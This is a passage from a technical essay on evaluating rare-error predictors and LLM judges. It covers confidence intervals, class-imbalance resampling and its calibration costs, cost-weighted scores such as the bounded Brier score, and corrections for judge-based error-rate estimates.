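The problem partly explains a discouraging result from Kulatilleke and Samarakoon's *Empirical study of Machine Learning Classifier Evaluation Metrics behavior* (2022). They generated 10,000 labels, flipped some at random and compared eight measures, including F1 and the G-mean. When 0.1% of the labels were positive, every measure was poor at showing how much better one classifier was than another. That share of 10,000 labels is only ten positives, and their lowest share, 0.01%, is one.

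Intervals for the BSS are harder to calculate, because the BSS is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, 2008) derives an exact formula for the sampling variance of the Brier score, but only approximations for the variance and bias of the BSS against the base rate. In its synthetic examples, it took a few hundred forecasts to establish that a forecaster of infrequent events had any skill. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives similar approximations for reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

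With 1,000 answers and 10 errors, the predictor with the narrow review list has a BSS of 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.09, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.36. The interval would exclude zero with about 1,100 answers, or about ten times as many if errors and flags were both ten times rarer.

### Bootstrapping

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for any measure and needs no formula. An evaluator draws 1,000 answers at random from the 1,000 tested, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator recalculates the score on this resample, repeats the process many times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two predictors, the evaluator can calculate the difference between their scores on each resample. CAWCR's *Confidence intervals for verification scores*, a guide for meteorologists, recommends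 using intervals to check whether differences between competing forecast systems are real.

METplus warns that the simple version of this interval tends to be too narrow, and offers a bias correction called BCa. It also warns that the bootstrap can be inaccurate if the cases are not independent. For example, when agents attempt the same task several times, the evaluator should resample whole tasks instead of single runs.

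The bootstrap is unreliable when a test contains few errors. If there are only three errors and the predictor flags all three, sensitivity is 1 in every resample that contains an error, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses binomial probabilities directly, runs from 0.29 to 1. About 5% of the resamples would contain no errors, which leaves their sensitivity undefined.

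### A test with no errors

With a base rate of 0.1%, a test of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no errors. Sensitivity and the G-mean are then undefined, and so is the BSS if its reference is the base rate of the test data. If the reference comes from earlier data, the BSS is defined but uninformative, because the predictor that gives the lowest error probabilities scores best. A predictor that assigns every answer a risk of 0 gets a perfect BSS of 1.

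Such a test still puts an upper limit on the model's error rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 0 errors in 1,000 answers extends up to 0.37%, so the test rules out an error rate of 1% but not one of 0.3%.

Serafini and colleagues use the same intervals to decide when data justify preferring one forecast to another. They compare a constant forecast of 0.001 with one a third as high over 10,000 cases. The Brier score clearly favors the higher forecast only after more than 12 events, and the lower one only after fewer than 2. If the higher forecast is correct, 10 events are expected, and the chance of more than 12 is about 21%. So even with 10,000 cases, the test would usually fail to detect that the lower forecast was too low by a factor of three.

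### Mistakes in the answer key

The G-mean's independence from the base rate also assumes that the test labels are accurate. Suppose that the people who check the answers mislabel 2% of them at random, and that an error predictor is in fact perfect. Its measured scores would be:

| True base rate | Measured G-mean | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.49 |
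| 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.09 |

With a true base rate of 0.1%, 100,000 answers contain 100 errors. The checkers correctly label 98 of these as errors, but they also mislabel 1,998 correct answers as errors. The perfect predictor flags only 98 of these 2,096 labeled errors, so its measured sensitivity is 0.05. Before concluding that a predictor misses most rare errors, an evaluator should therefore recheck the labeled errors that it did not flag.

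## Rebalancing the training data: higher G-mean, lower Brier skill

If only 5% of the training answers are wrong, an error predictor may estimate every answer's risk of error at below the usual 50% threshold and so flag none. Many developers respond by resampling, changing the training data until the two classes are the same size. Random undersampling discards cases of the common class, random oversampling duplicates cases of the rare one, and SMOTE creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between similar real ones.

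Resampling usually raises the G-mean at a threshold of 0.5, but it can make the probabilities much worse than a constant forecast of the base rate.

### The ovarian cancer study

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) shows both effects clearly. The study used data on 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. The predictors were the woman's age, the tumour's diameter and the number of small outgrowths in it. The researchers fitted logistic regressions to four fifths of the data, first without resampling and then after each of the three kinds of resampling, and tested every model on the other 674 women.

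The table gives the results for ordinary logistic regression on the original data and the range for the alternatives. The G-means are calculated from the two rates.

| Training data | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | G-mean | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Original | 0.192 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.06 |
| Resampled | 0.5 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.71–0.76 | −1.32 to −1.50 |

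Resampling raised the G-mean considerably, but so did lowering the threshold to 0.192, the base rate of the training data. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for all the models, so resampling did not improve how well they separated malignant tumours from benign ones.

The calibration intercept is the amount one must add to the predicted log odds to make the predictions right on average. An intercept of −1.32 to −1.50 means that the resampled models' odds of cancer were about four times too high. Such overestimates could lead to unnecessary surgery. The researchers calculated that, at risk thresholds of 0.3 or higher, treating no one would have been better than following these models.

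The same pattern appeared in simulations of 24 kinds of data set, with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. The median AUROC after resampling was never higher than with the original data. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when positives were rare. With 2,500 cases and a base rate of 1%, undersampling leaves about 25 cases of each class.

### Why the probabilities rise

Suppose that a share π of the training answers are wrong. To balance the classes, undersampling keeps all the wrong answers and a random share π/(1 − π) of the correct ones. Consider a group of similar answers with a true risk of error *q*, so that the odds of an error are *q*/(1 − *q*). The group keeps all of its wrong answers but loses most of its correct ones, so the odds become

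$$k \times \frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad k = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

With a base rate of 5%, *k* is 19. A group with a true risk of 5% has odds of 1:19, which undersampling turns into 1:1. A predictor that learns these data accurately will therefore predict a risk of 50% for that group, 16% for a group with a true risk of 1%, and 83% for one with a true risk of 20%. Oversampling until there are 19 copies of each wrong answer has the same effect on the odds.

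The ovarian cancer results fit this explanation well. The training data contained 518 malignant tumours and 2,177 benign ones, so *k* was 4.2. The expected calibration intercept is −ln 4.2, or −1.44, which is within the observed range. In the simulations with a base rate of 1%, the expected intercept is −4.6, and the observed medians were −4.5 or lower.

The effect on the Brier skill score can be very large. If every answer has a true risk of 5%, a predictor trained on the original data should forecast 5% each time, for a BSS of 0. After balancing, it forecasts 50% each time. Its Brier score is then 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for the reference forecast, so

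$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{0.25}{0.0475} = -4.3$$

A predictor that can distinguish between answers also loses skill. One example is the calibrated predictor from the beginning, which divided 1,000 answers into a riskier group of 80 and a safer group of 920. Multiplying its odds by 19 gives:

| Training data | Probability for the 80 | Probability for the 920 | BSS | G-mean, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
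| Original | 0.375 | 0.022 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.92 | 0.30 | −1.8 | 0.75 |

The predictor puts the same answers in the same two groups with or without balancing. A reader would conclude from the G-mean alone that balancing had turned a useless predictor into a good one, and from the BSS alone that it had done the opposite.

### Two repairs

The first repair is to divide the predicted odds by *k*. If the balanced model gives a probability *p*, the corrected probability is

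$$\frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}$$

This turns 0.92 and 0.30 back into 0.375 and 0.022, which restores the BSS to 0.19. But the G-mean at a threshold of 0.5 also goes back to 0, so anyone who needs labels has to lower the threshold too.

The second repair is to train on the original data and only lower the threshold. A balanced model flags an answer when *k* times the answer's true odds of error exceeds 1, which happens exactly when its true risk exceeds π. A calibrated model trained on the original data therefore gives the same labels if its threshold is π. In the example, a threshold of 0.05 gives a G-mean of 0.75 and leaves the BSS at 0.19.

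Neither repair changes AUROC, because neither changes the ranking of the answers. The correction formula keeps the probabilities in the same order, and moving the threshold does not alter them.

*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) derives the same threshold and compares it with resampling on 11 data sets. The comparison used TabPFN, a model that classifies new cases from labelled examples in its input, without further training. Its average balanced accuracy was 0.710 with no correction, 0.779 with undersampling and 0.793 with the threshold at the base rate. Accuracy on the less accurate of the two classes was slightly higher with undersampling (0.737) than with the threshold (0.729). Duplicating rare cases lowered balanced accuracy to 0.621.

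The odds correction works less reliably, because real learners do not always reproduce the frequencies in their training data. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues) found that a correction for artificially balanced data generally improved calibration without changing discrimination, in simulations and on data from a stroke trial. But *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) advises against using the formula for tree-based models trained on undersampled data.

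Researchers used random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict wildfires in part of Alberta. Only 0.06% of the training cases were fires. After undersampling and correction, the predicted number of fires should not have depended on how many cases without fires they had kept or on the forest's settings, but the highest prediction was over 40% above the lowest.

One reason is that the formula magnifies small differences between high probabilities. In a simulation that kept 3% of the common class, the highest probabilities from two forests were 0.984 and 0.952. The formula turned these into 0.649 and 0.373. Phelps and colleagues recommend learning the correction from data instead by comparing the model's probabilities with observed outcomes.

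*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) reports tests in which the formula also failed for SMOTE. With gradient boosting, another tree-based method, it increased the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.090 to 0.096. A correction learned from held-out data reduced the gap to 0.026, but AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.835, partly because the held-out cases were no longer available for training. Liu attributes the formula's failure to SMOTE changing what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Judging by the figures, another reason is probably that SMOTE had hardly worsened these models' calibration, so dividing the odds by *k* overcorrected them.

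### Evidence from other models

The ovarian cancer study tested only logistic regression. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) compared six learning methods in simulations. At a base rate of 2%, undersampling raised the Brier score of logistic regression from 0.02 to 0.19, which corresponds to a BSS of about −8.7. Resampling made most of the other models overestimate risk too. Random forests trained on duplicated cases often avoided this in the simulations, but they also overestimated risk when used to predict deaths in intensive care from real data.

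Carriero and colleagues then shifted each model's log odds to make its average forecast correct. This removed most of the differences in Brier score, but many forecasts from models trained on oversampled data were still too extreme. Even after the correction, models trained on resampled data were rarely better calibrated than models trained on the original data.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. The skill scores below are calculated from the paper's Brier scores and each data set's base rate.

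| Outcome | Base rate | AUROC, original → undersampled | BSS, original | BSS, undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Pima women | 34.9% | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.18 | −0.53 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.10 | −1.15 |
| Death in hospital, sepsis | 7.4% | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.02 | −2.30 |
| Death within 48 hours, intensive care | 4.6% | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.23 | −2.53 |

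AUROC barely changes, while the loss of skill grows as the outcome becomes rarer and *k* increases. Some of the study's other Brier scores do not fit the stated base rates, so the table leaves them out.

In one task, predicting cardiovascular deaths, SMOTE improved the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.176. However, the model trained on the original data already had a calibration intercept of −3.30, about what balancing the classes would produce at a base rate of roughly 3%. That model may already have been giving extra weight to the rare class. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of resampling.

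Liu's results show that a developer who checks only F1 could easily miss the damage to the Brier score. Across five data sets and two kinds of tree ensemble, undersampling raised average F1 from 0.530 to 0.555 but worsened the Brier score from 0.111 to 0.177. SMOTE raised F1 to 0.546 and did much less harm to these models' Brier score, which rose only to 0.114.

On the most imbalanced data set, with 70 negatives per positive, undersampling increased the average calibration gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set that remained, because another random sample of about 50 cases gave nearly the same gap. But that sample was also balanced, so the test cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. Balancing multiplies the odds by 70, which would alone be enough to cause a very large gap.

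Precision usually falls as well. In *The Impact of Class Rebalancing Techniques*, Tantithamthavorn, Hassan and Matsumoto (2018) used 101 data sets to test models that predict which parts of a program contain defects. Resampling raised recall and lowered precision but did not affect AUROC. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, de Andrade and colleagues found similar effects in models predicting kidney failure and death among 17,018 hospital patients with COVID-19.

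### When resampling may help

The case for resampling is strongest when a learner would otherwise fail to learn the rare class. For example, SHRINK labelled everything negative when it maximised accuracy on imbalanced data. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) provides some evidence that neural networks can have a similar problem. Musayev trained four kinds of model on 45 tasks and measured the change in F1 relative to a model trained on the original data with a threshold of 0.5. Musayev tuned thresholds on separate validation data.

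| Model | Tuned threshold only | SMOTE and tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |

Musayev concludes that SMOTE helps on average, but only the neural network did better with SMOTE than with a tuned threshold alone. This may be because the networks used early stopping, which ends training when results on held-out data no longer improve. If those results are measured by accuracy, training can end before the network has learned to recognise a rare class. Thirty of the 45 tasks were synthetic and the other 15 came from only three sources, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other data. The comparison also used F1, which does not measure how SMOTE affected the predicted probabilities.

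Resampling occasionally improves the ranking too. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with a 2% base rate, it improved discrimination for support vector machines and random forests but worsened it for XGBoost. When Andersen and colleagues predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements, undersampling raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But it also worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118, so the model would need recalibration before anyone relied on its probabilities.

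Combining many models, each trained on a different undersampled set, discards less information than training a single model on one such set. In *CLIMB* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 73 data sets, these ensembles were among the best methods. On mildly imbalanced data, one of them raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 79.7%, while a single tree trained on undersampled data reached only 73.3% and had a lower F1 than the baseline. But the baseline was also a single tree, so much of the ensembles' advantage may come from averaging 100 trees. Carriero and colleagues tested two ensembles of this kind, and both overestimated risk.

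Undersampling also saves computation. The computation needed for a TabPFN prediction grows with the square of the number of examples in its input, so halving the examples cuts it to about a quarter. For data like the Alberta wildfire records, with well over a thousand negatives per positive, a developer may reasonably discard most of the negatives and then recalibrate the model on data with the original base rate.

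## Choosing a score by its use: reviewing answers and estimating error rates

Rebalancing can improve a predictor's G-mean while ruining its Brier skill score, so anyone choosing a predictor has to decide which score suits its intended use. Researchers have disagreed about whether the Brier score can show which medical test to use, and about how to choose an automated judge for comparing language models' error rates.

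### Two tests for cancer that has spread

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know whether a patient's cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, as it has in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes does fairly little harm, but if the surgeon leaves cancerous ones behind, the cancer comes back. One test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients.

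| Strategy | Cancers missed | Unnecessary operations | BS, results read as 1 and 0 | BS, observed frequencies | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 10 | 400 | 0.41 | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| Specific test | 100 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.117 | 0.098 |
| Operate on everyone | 0 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.158 |
| Operate on no one | 200 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0 |

The specific test has the better Brier score whichever way we convert the results into probabilities. With observed frequencies as the probabilities, its BSS is 0.27, compared with 0.13 for the sensitive test. The G-mean is 0.69 for both tests, so it does not distinguish between them.

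Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here *t* is the lowest risk at which a patient would want treatment. A patient whose *t* is 5% is in effect willing to accept 19 unnecessary operations to avoid one missed cancer. For this patient, the sensitive test's 10 missed cancers and 400 unnecessary operations are equivalent to 10 × 19 + 400 = 590 unnecessary operations, and the specific test's mistakes are equivalent to 1,940. Operating on everyone would mean 800 unnecessary operations, which is still better than using the specific test.

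The Brier score and net benefit also rank two miscalibrated models in opposite orders. The model that overestimates risk has a worse Brier score than the one that underestimates it (0.171 against 0.154) but a higher net benefit at a 5% risk threshold (0.158 against 0.148).

Assel and colleagues object to some uses of the Brier score, but they accept that it measures the overall quality of predictions and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models. Hoessly likewise separates the accuracy of probabilities from their clinical usefulness, and suggests measuring usefulness with net benefit.

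### The Brier score as an average over costs

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2026) replies that the Brier score does measure the loss from decisions, but averages it over situations no surgeon would face.

Suppose that acting on a case costs *C* and that failing to act on a positive case costs *L*. The cost ratio is *c* = *C*/*L*. In units of *L*, a false alarm wastes *c*. A miss loses only 1 − *c*, because acting would itself have cost *c*. The average loss compared with perfect decisions is the regret:

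$$R(c) = c \times \frac{FP}{N} + (1-c) \times \frac{FN}{N}$$

If the probabilities are calibrated, the best policy is to act whenever the risk exceeds *c*, a result that *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) proves.

Now take a single case with a forecast of *p* and let *c* vary from 0 to 1. If the case is positive, the policy misses it whenever *c* is above *p*. If it is negative, the policy raises a false alarm whenever *c* is below *p*. Adding up the regret over all values of *c* gives

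$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2}$$

These are half the squared errors for a positive and a negative case. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret, with every cost ratio from 0 to 1 given equal weight. (The paper's main text omits the factor of two, but a proof in its appendix includes it.)

The specific test did so well because half of that weight falls on cost ratios above 0.5, where an unnecessary operation would be worse than a missed cancer.

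Other measures weight the cost ratios differently. Accuracy depends only on the regret at *c* = 0.5, where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that about 56% of the relevant papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, reported accuracy. Log loss weights each cost ratio by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so ratios near 0 and 1 count most, which is why it is so sensitive to very small probabilities.

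The paper's own proposal is to average regret only over a plausible range of cost ratios, from *a* to *b*. To calculate this bounded Brier score, one raises every forecast below *a* to *a* and lowers every forecast above *b* to *b*. The outcomes, which are 0 or 1, get the same treatment. With a tilde for the adjusted values,

$$\text{BS}_{[a,b]} = \frac{1}{b-a}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\tilde{p}_i - y_i)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\tilde{y}_i - y_i)^2\right]$$

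For cost ratios between 5% and 20%, the sensitive test scores 0.12 and the specific test 0.18, so the sensitive test is now better. Operating on everyone scores 0.20 and operating on no one 0.35. On the bounded score, the specific test is still slightly better than operating on everyone, although its net benefit at 5% is lower. This is because operating on everyone is better than the specific test only for cost ratios below about 12%, and the range extends to 20%.

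The choice of a range of thresholds can also change which model scores best on real data. Guidelines for giving the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer set different risk thresholds of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues adjusted one model for a 2% threshold, which worsened its Brier score from 0.0263 to 0.0415. But for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, its regret was 18% lower than that of any of the other three models they tested.

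Someone still has to choose the range, just as users of net benefit have to choose a threshold. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) had already proposed weighting the cost ratios by clinical needs, using a smooth distribution instead of a range with fixed ends. Flores and colleagues argue that experts find it easier to name plausible limits than to describe the spread of such a distribution.

The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper. If the range is 5% to 20%, forecasts of 0% and 4% always get the same score. This doesn't matter to a surgeon who would not operate in either case, but it makes the score unsuitable for judging probabilities that other people will use for other decisions.

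This seems to me to be a matter of scope more than a real contradiction.

 Assel and colleagues are right about the ordinary Brier score, and the bounded version meets their objection by adopting their premise that costs matter.

### A queue of answers for human review

The same reasoning applies to checking a model's answers. If a check takes six minutes and always finds any error, and an undetected error takes two to ten hours to fix, the cost ratio is between 1% and 5%.

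In the earlier example, the two predictors produce a narrow and a broad review list for 10,000 answers. Switching from the narrow list to the broad one finds 20 more errors but adds 850 false alarms, or 42.5 for each extra error. The switch is worthwhile if the cost ratio is below 1/43.5, or 2.3%, meaning that an undetected error wastes more than about 4 hours and 20 minutes.

A bounded skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's bounded Brier score to the base-rate forecast's. It is the share of the base-rate forecast's regret that the predictor removes. The table assumes calibrated probabilities.

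| Review list | G-mean | BSS | Bounded skill, cost ratio 1–5% | Bounded skill, cost ratio 0.5–2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Broad | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

Both predictors are far more useful for this job than their ordinary skill scores suggest. The narrow list is better if the time to fix an error ranges from two to ten hours, and the broad list is better if it ranges from five to twenty.

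Many review teams instead have a fixed capacity and can check only *K* answers a day. Flores and colleagues show that costs then drop out of the comparison. If the *K* answers include TP errors out of a total of *E*, there are *K* − TP false alarms and *E* − TP misses, so the total regret is

$$c(K - TP) + (1-c)(E - TP) = cK + (1-c)E - TP$$

Only the last term depends on the predictor, so the best predictor for such a team is the one with the most errors among the *K* answers it rates riskiest, whatever its BSS or G-mean.

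### The costs hidden in the G-mean

A team that picks the threshold with the highest G-mean also accepts a cost ratio, usually without knowing it. To find that ratio, recall that flagging one more answer with risk *q* changes sensitivity and specificity in proportion to *q*/π and (1 − *q*)/(1 − π). The product of the two rates increases if

$$\text{specificity} \times \frac{q}{\pi} > \text{sensitivity} \times \frac{1-q}{1-\pi}$$

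The best threshold is the risk at which the two sides are equal:

$$t = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}} = \frac{TP}{TP + TN}$$

A general theorem in *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (Yan, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) leads to the same formula. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold *t*, so finding *t* takes a search.

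A threshold of *t* treats one miss as equivalent to (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms, which is

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\text{specificity}}{\text{sensitivity}}$$

When sensitivity and specificity are equal, a missed error counts under the G-mean as much as 99 false alarms if 1% of answers are wrong, 19 if 5% are wrong, and 999 if 0.1% are wrong. With Youden's J, these weights apply even when sensitivity and specificity differ.

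Youden wrote in 1950 that J treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this holds only when half of the cases are positive. Smits doubts that people's preferences change with the base rate. An oncologist, for example, would hardly consider a missed lung cancer less serious in men because men get the disease more often.

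The same objection applies to model errors. If an update reduces a model's error rate from 5% to 1%, the G-mean counts each missed error as much as 99 false alarms, up from 19, although an error does the same harm as before.

A weight of 99 is reasonable when a check takes six minutes and an error takes ten hours to fix. Smits makes a similar case for J in screening for rare diseases, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. The weights may also be roughly right when rarer errors are more serious. In Metzger's Pali translations, they would be about 7 false alarms for an error of any kind and 33 for a major one. But the weights won't always match how serious the errors are, and a team that knows how much harm missed errors and false alarms do can set the threshold directly.

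Choosing a threshold by F1 can also lead to higher costs, which the score doesn't show. Baygin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a threshold in an example with stated costs. The threshold with the highest F1 had a cost of 473.5 per 1,000 cases on the test data, compared with 279.5 for one chosen to minimise cost on separate data.

### Comparing models with an automated judge

Someone who wants to know which of two models makes more errors only needs to estimate how common each model's errors are, not find every error. The usual method is to have an automated judge, often another language model, label a sample of each model's outputs. Collot and colleagues argue that the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, and so the highest J, is best for this.

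Their reason is a short calculation. The total share of outputs that a judge flags is

$$w = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity}) = (1-\text{specificity}) + J\pi$$

The first term is the same for both models, so the difference between their flagged shares is *J* times the difference between their error rates. If two models err 16% and 6% of the time, a judge with a *J* of 0.5 turns the 10-point gap in error rates into a 5-point gap in flagged shares. *J* is therefore the fraction of the real difference that appears in the flagged shares, which is close to Peirce's original idea of *J* as the share of forecasts that are infallible.

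Collot and colleagues tested the argument in 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each had five models with error rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges whose sensitivity and false-alarm rate were random numbers between 0 and 1. They chose a judge by its score on a labelled test set, then checked how many pairs of models that judge put in the right order.

| Measure used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
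|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 (average of both classes' F1) | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

When errors were rare in the labelled set, the loss from using accuracy more than doubled, while the loss from using balanced accuracy rose only slightly. But the models' own error rates stayed between 1% and 50%, so the simulations provide little evidence about comparing models that rarely err. The simulations also probably exaggerate the advantage of balanced accuracy over the other measures, because half of the random judges are worse than guessing (they have a negative J). Such judges tend to reverse the order of the models, and few evaluators would consider using one.

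### Sampling noise

J measures how much a judge shrinks the difference between models' error rates, but not the random noise in that difference. With *n* independent outputs per model, each flagged share *w* has a standard error of √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*). When errors are rare, a judge that raises many false alarms has a larger *w* and therefore more noise.

For two models with error rates near π that differ by Δ, the gap divided by its standard error is

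$$\frac{J\Delta}{\sqrt{2w(1-w)/n}} = \text{MCC} \times \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi(1-\pi)/n}}$$

The fraction on the right is what a perfect judge would achieve. Detecting the same difference with a real judge therefore takes 1/MCC² times as many outputs. MCC² is also the best Brier skill score obtainable from the judge's labels, so that score determines how many more outputs are needed.

This weakens both examples in which Collot and colleagues say balanced accuracy identifies the better judge. The last column is calculated from their counts, assuming the models' error rates are close to the labelled set's base rate.

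| Base rate | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Outputs needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | A | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 5.5 times |
| 8.3% | B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 5.6 times |
| 20% | A | 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.225 | 8.0 times |
| 20% | B | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 6.0 times |

In the first example the two judges are practically tied. In the second, judge B is better despite its lower J, because it raises no false alarms.

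The difference can be much larger when errors are rare. Suppose one model errs 1% of the time and another 2%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.55 has a J of 0.50 and needs about 79,000 outputs from each model before the expected gap equals two standard errors. A cautious judge with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.99 has a lower J, 0.39, but needs only about 8,200. A perfect judge would need about 1,200.

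This assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models, which Collot and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. Language models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of related models. If two models both err 5% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 on one and 0.90 on the other, the shares of answers it flags differ by almost 5 percentage points.

### Recovering the true error rate

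To estimate a single model's error rate, an evaluator can solve the equation for the flagged share:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{w - (1-\text{specificity})}{J}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply to automated judges. Dividing by J restores the size of a difference between models but enlarges the noise by the same factor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

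Uncertainty about specificity can make the correction useless for rare errors even when J is high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, so J was 0.84. If the model flags 10% of a large set of pairs as similar, the corrected share is 8.1%. But the specificity was estimated from only 94 dissimilar pairs, 3 of which the model got wrong. At a true rate of 1%, the uncertainty in specificity alone would give the corrected estimate a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

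If a judge flags nothing, the share of answers it flags can't be corrected to estimate the error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one batch it flagged no failures, so the flagged share could not show how many there were.

Another approach is to choose the threshold at which misses and false alarms are equally numerous, so that the flagged share equals the true rate. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* recommends this for studies that estimate how common an impairment is. The method works only near the base rate used to set the threshold. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.96 correctly flags 10% of answers from a model that errs 10% of the time, but it flags 5.2% from a model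 that errs 2% of the time.

### When J and the G-mean disagree

J and the G-mean can rank judges differently:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) suggests the geometric mean when it is important to do well on every class. Balance between classes has no value in itself for comparing models. When two models truly differ by 10 points, the lopsided judge preserves 5.0 of them and the balanced judge 4.8.

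When sampling noise is included, which judge is better depends on how often the models err. The balanced judge needs 29% more outputs than the lopsided one at error rates near 50%, but the lopsided judge needs 8% more at rates near 10%. Both need the same number at an error rate of about 19%.

For a review queue, the choice of judge depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. Among 10,000 answers with 100 errors, the lopsided judge finds 21 more errors than the balanced one but raises 1,881 more false alarms, or about 90 for each extra error. The lopsided judge is the better choice only if missing one error is worse than raising about 90 false alarms.
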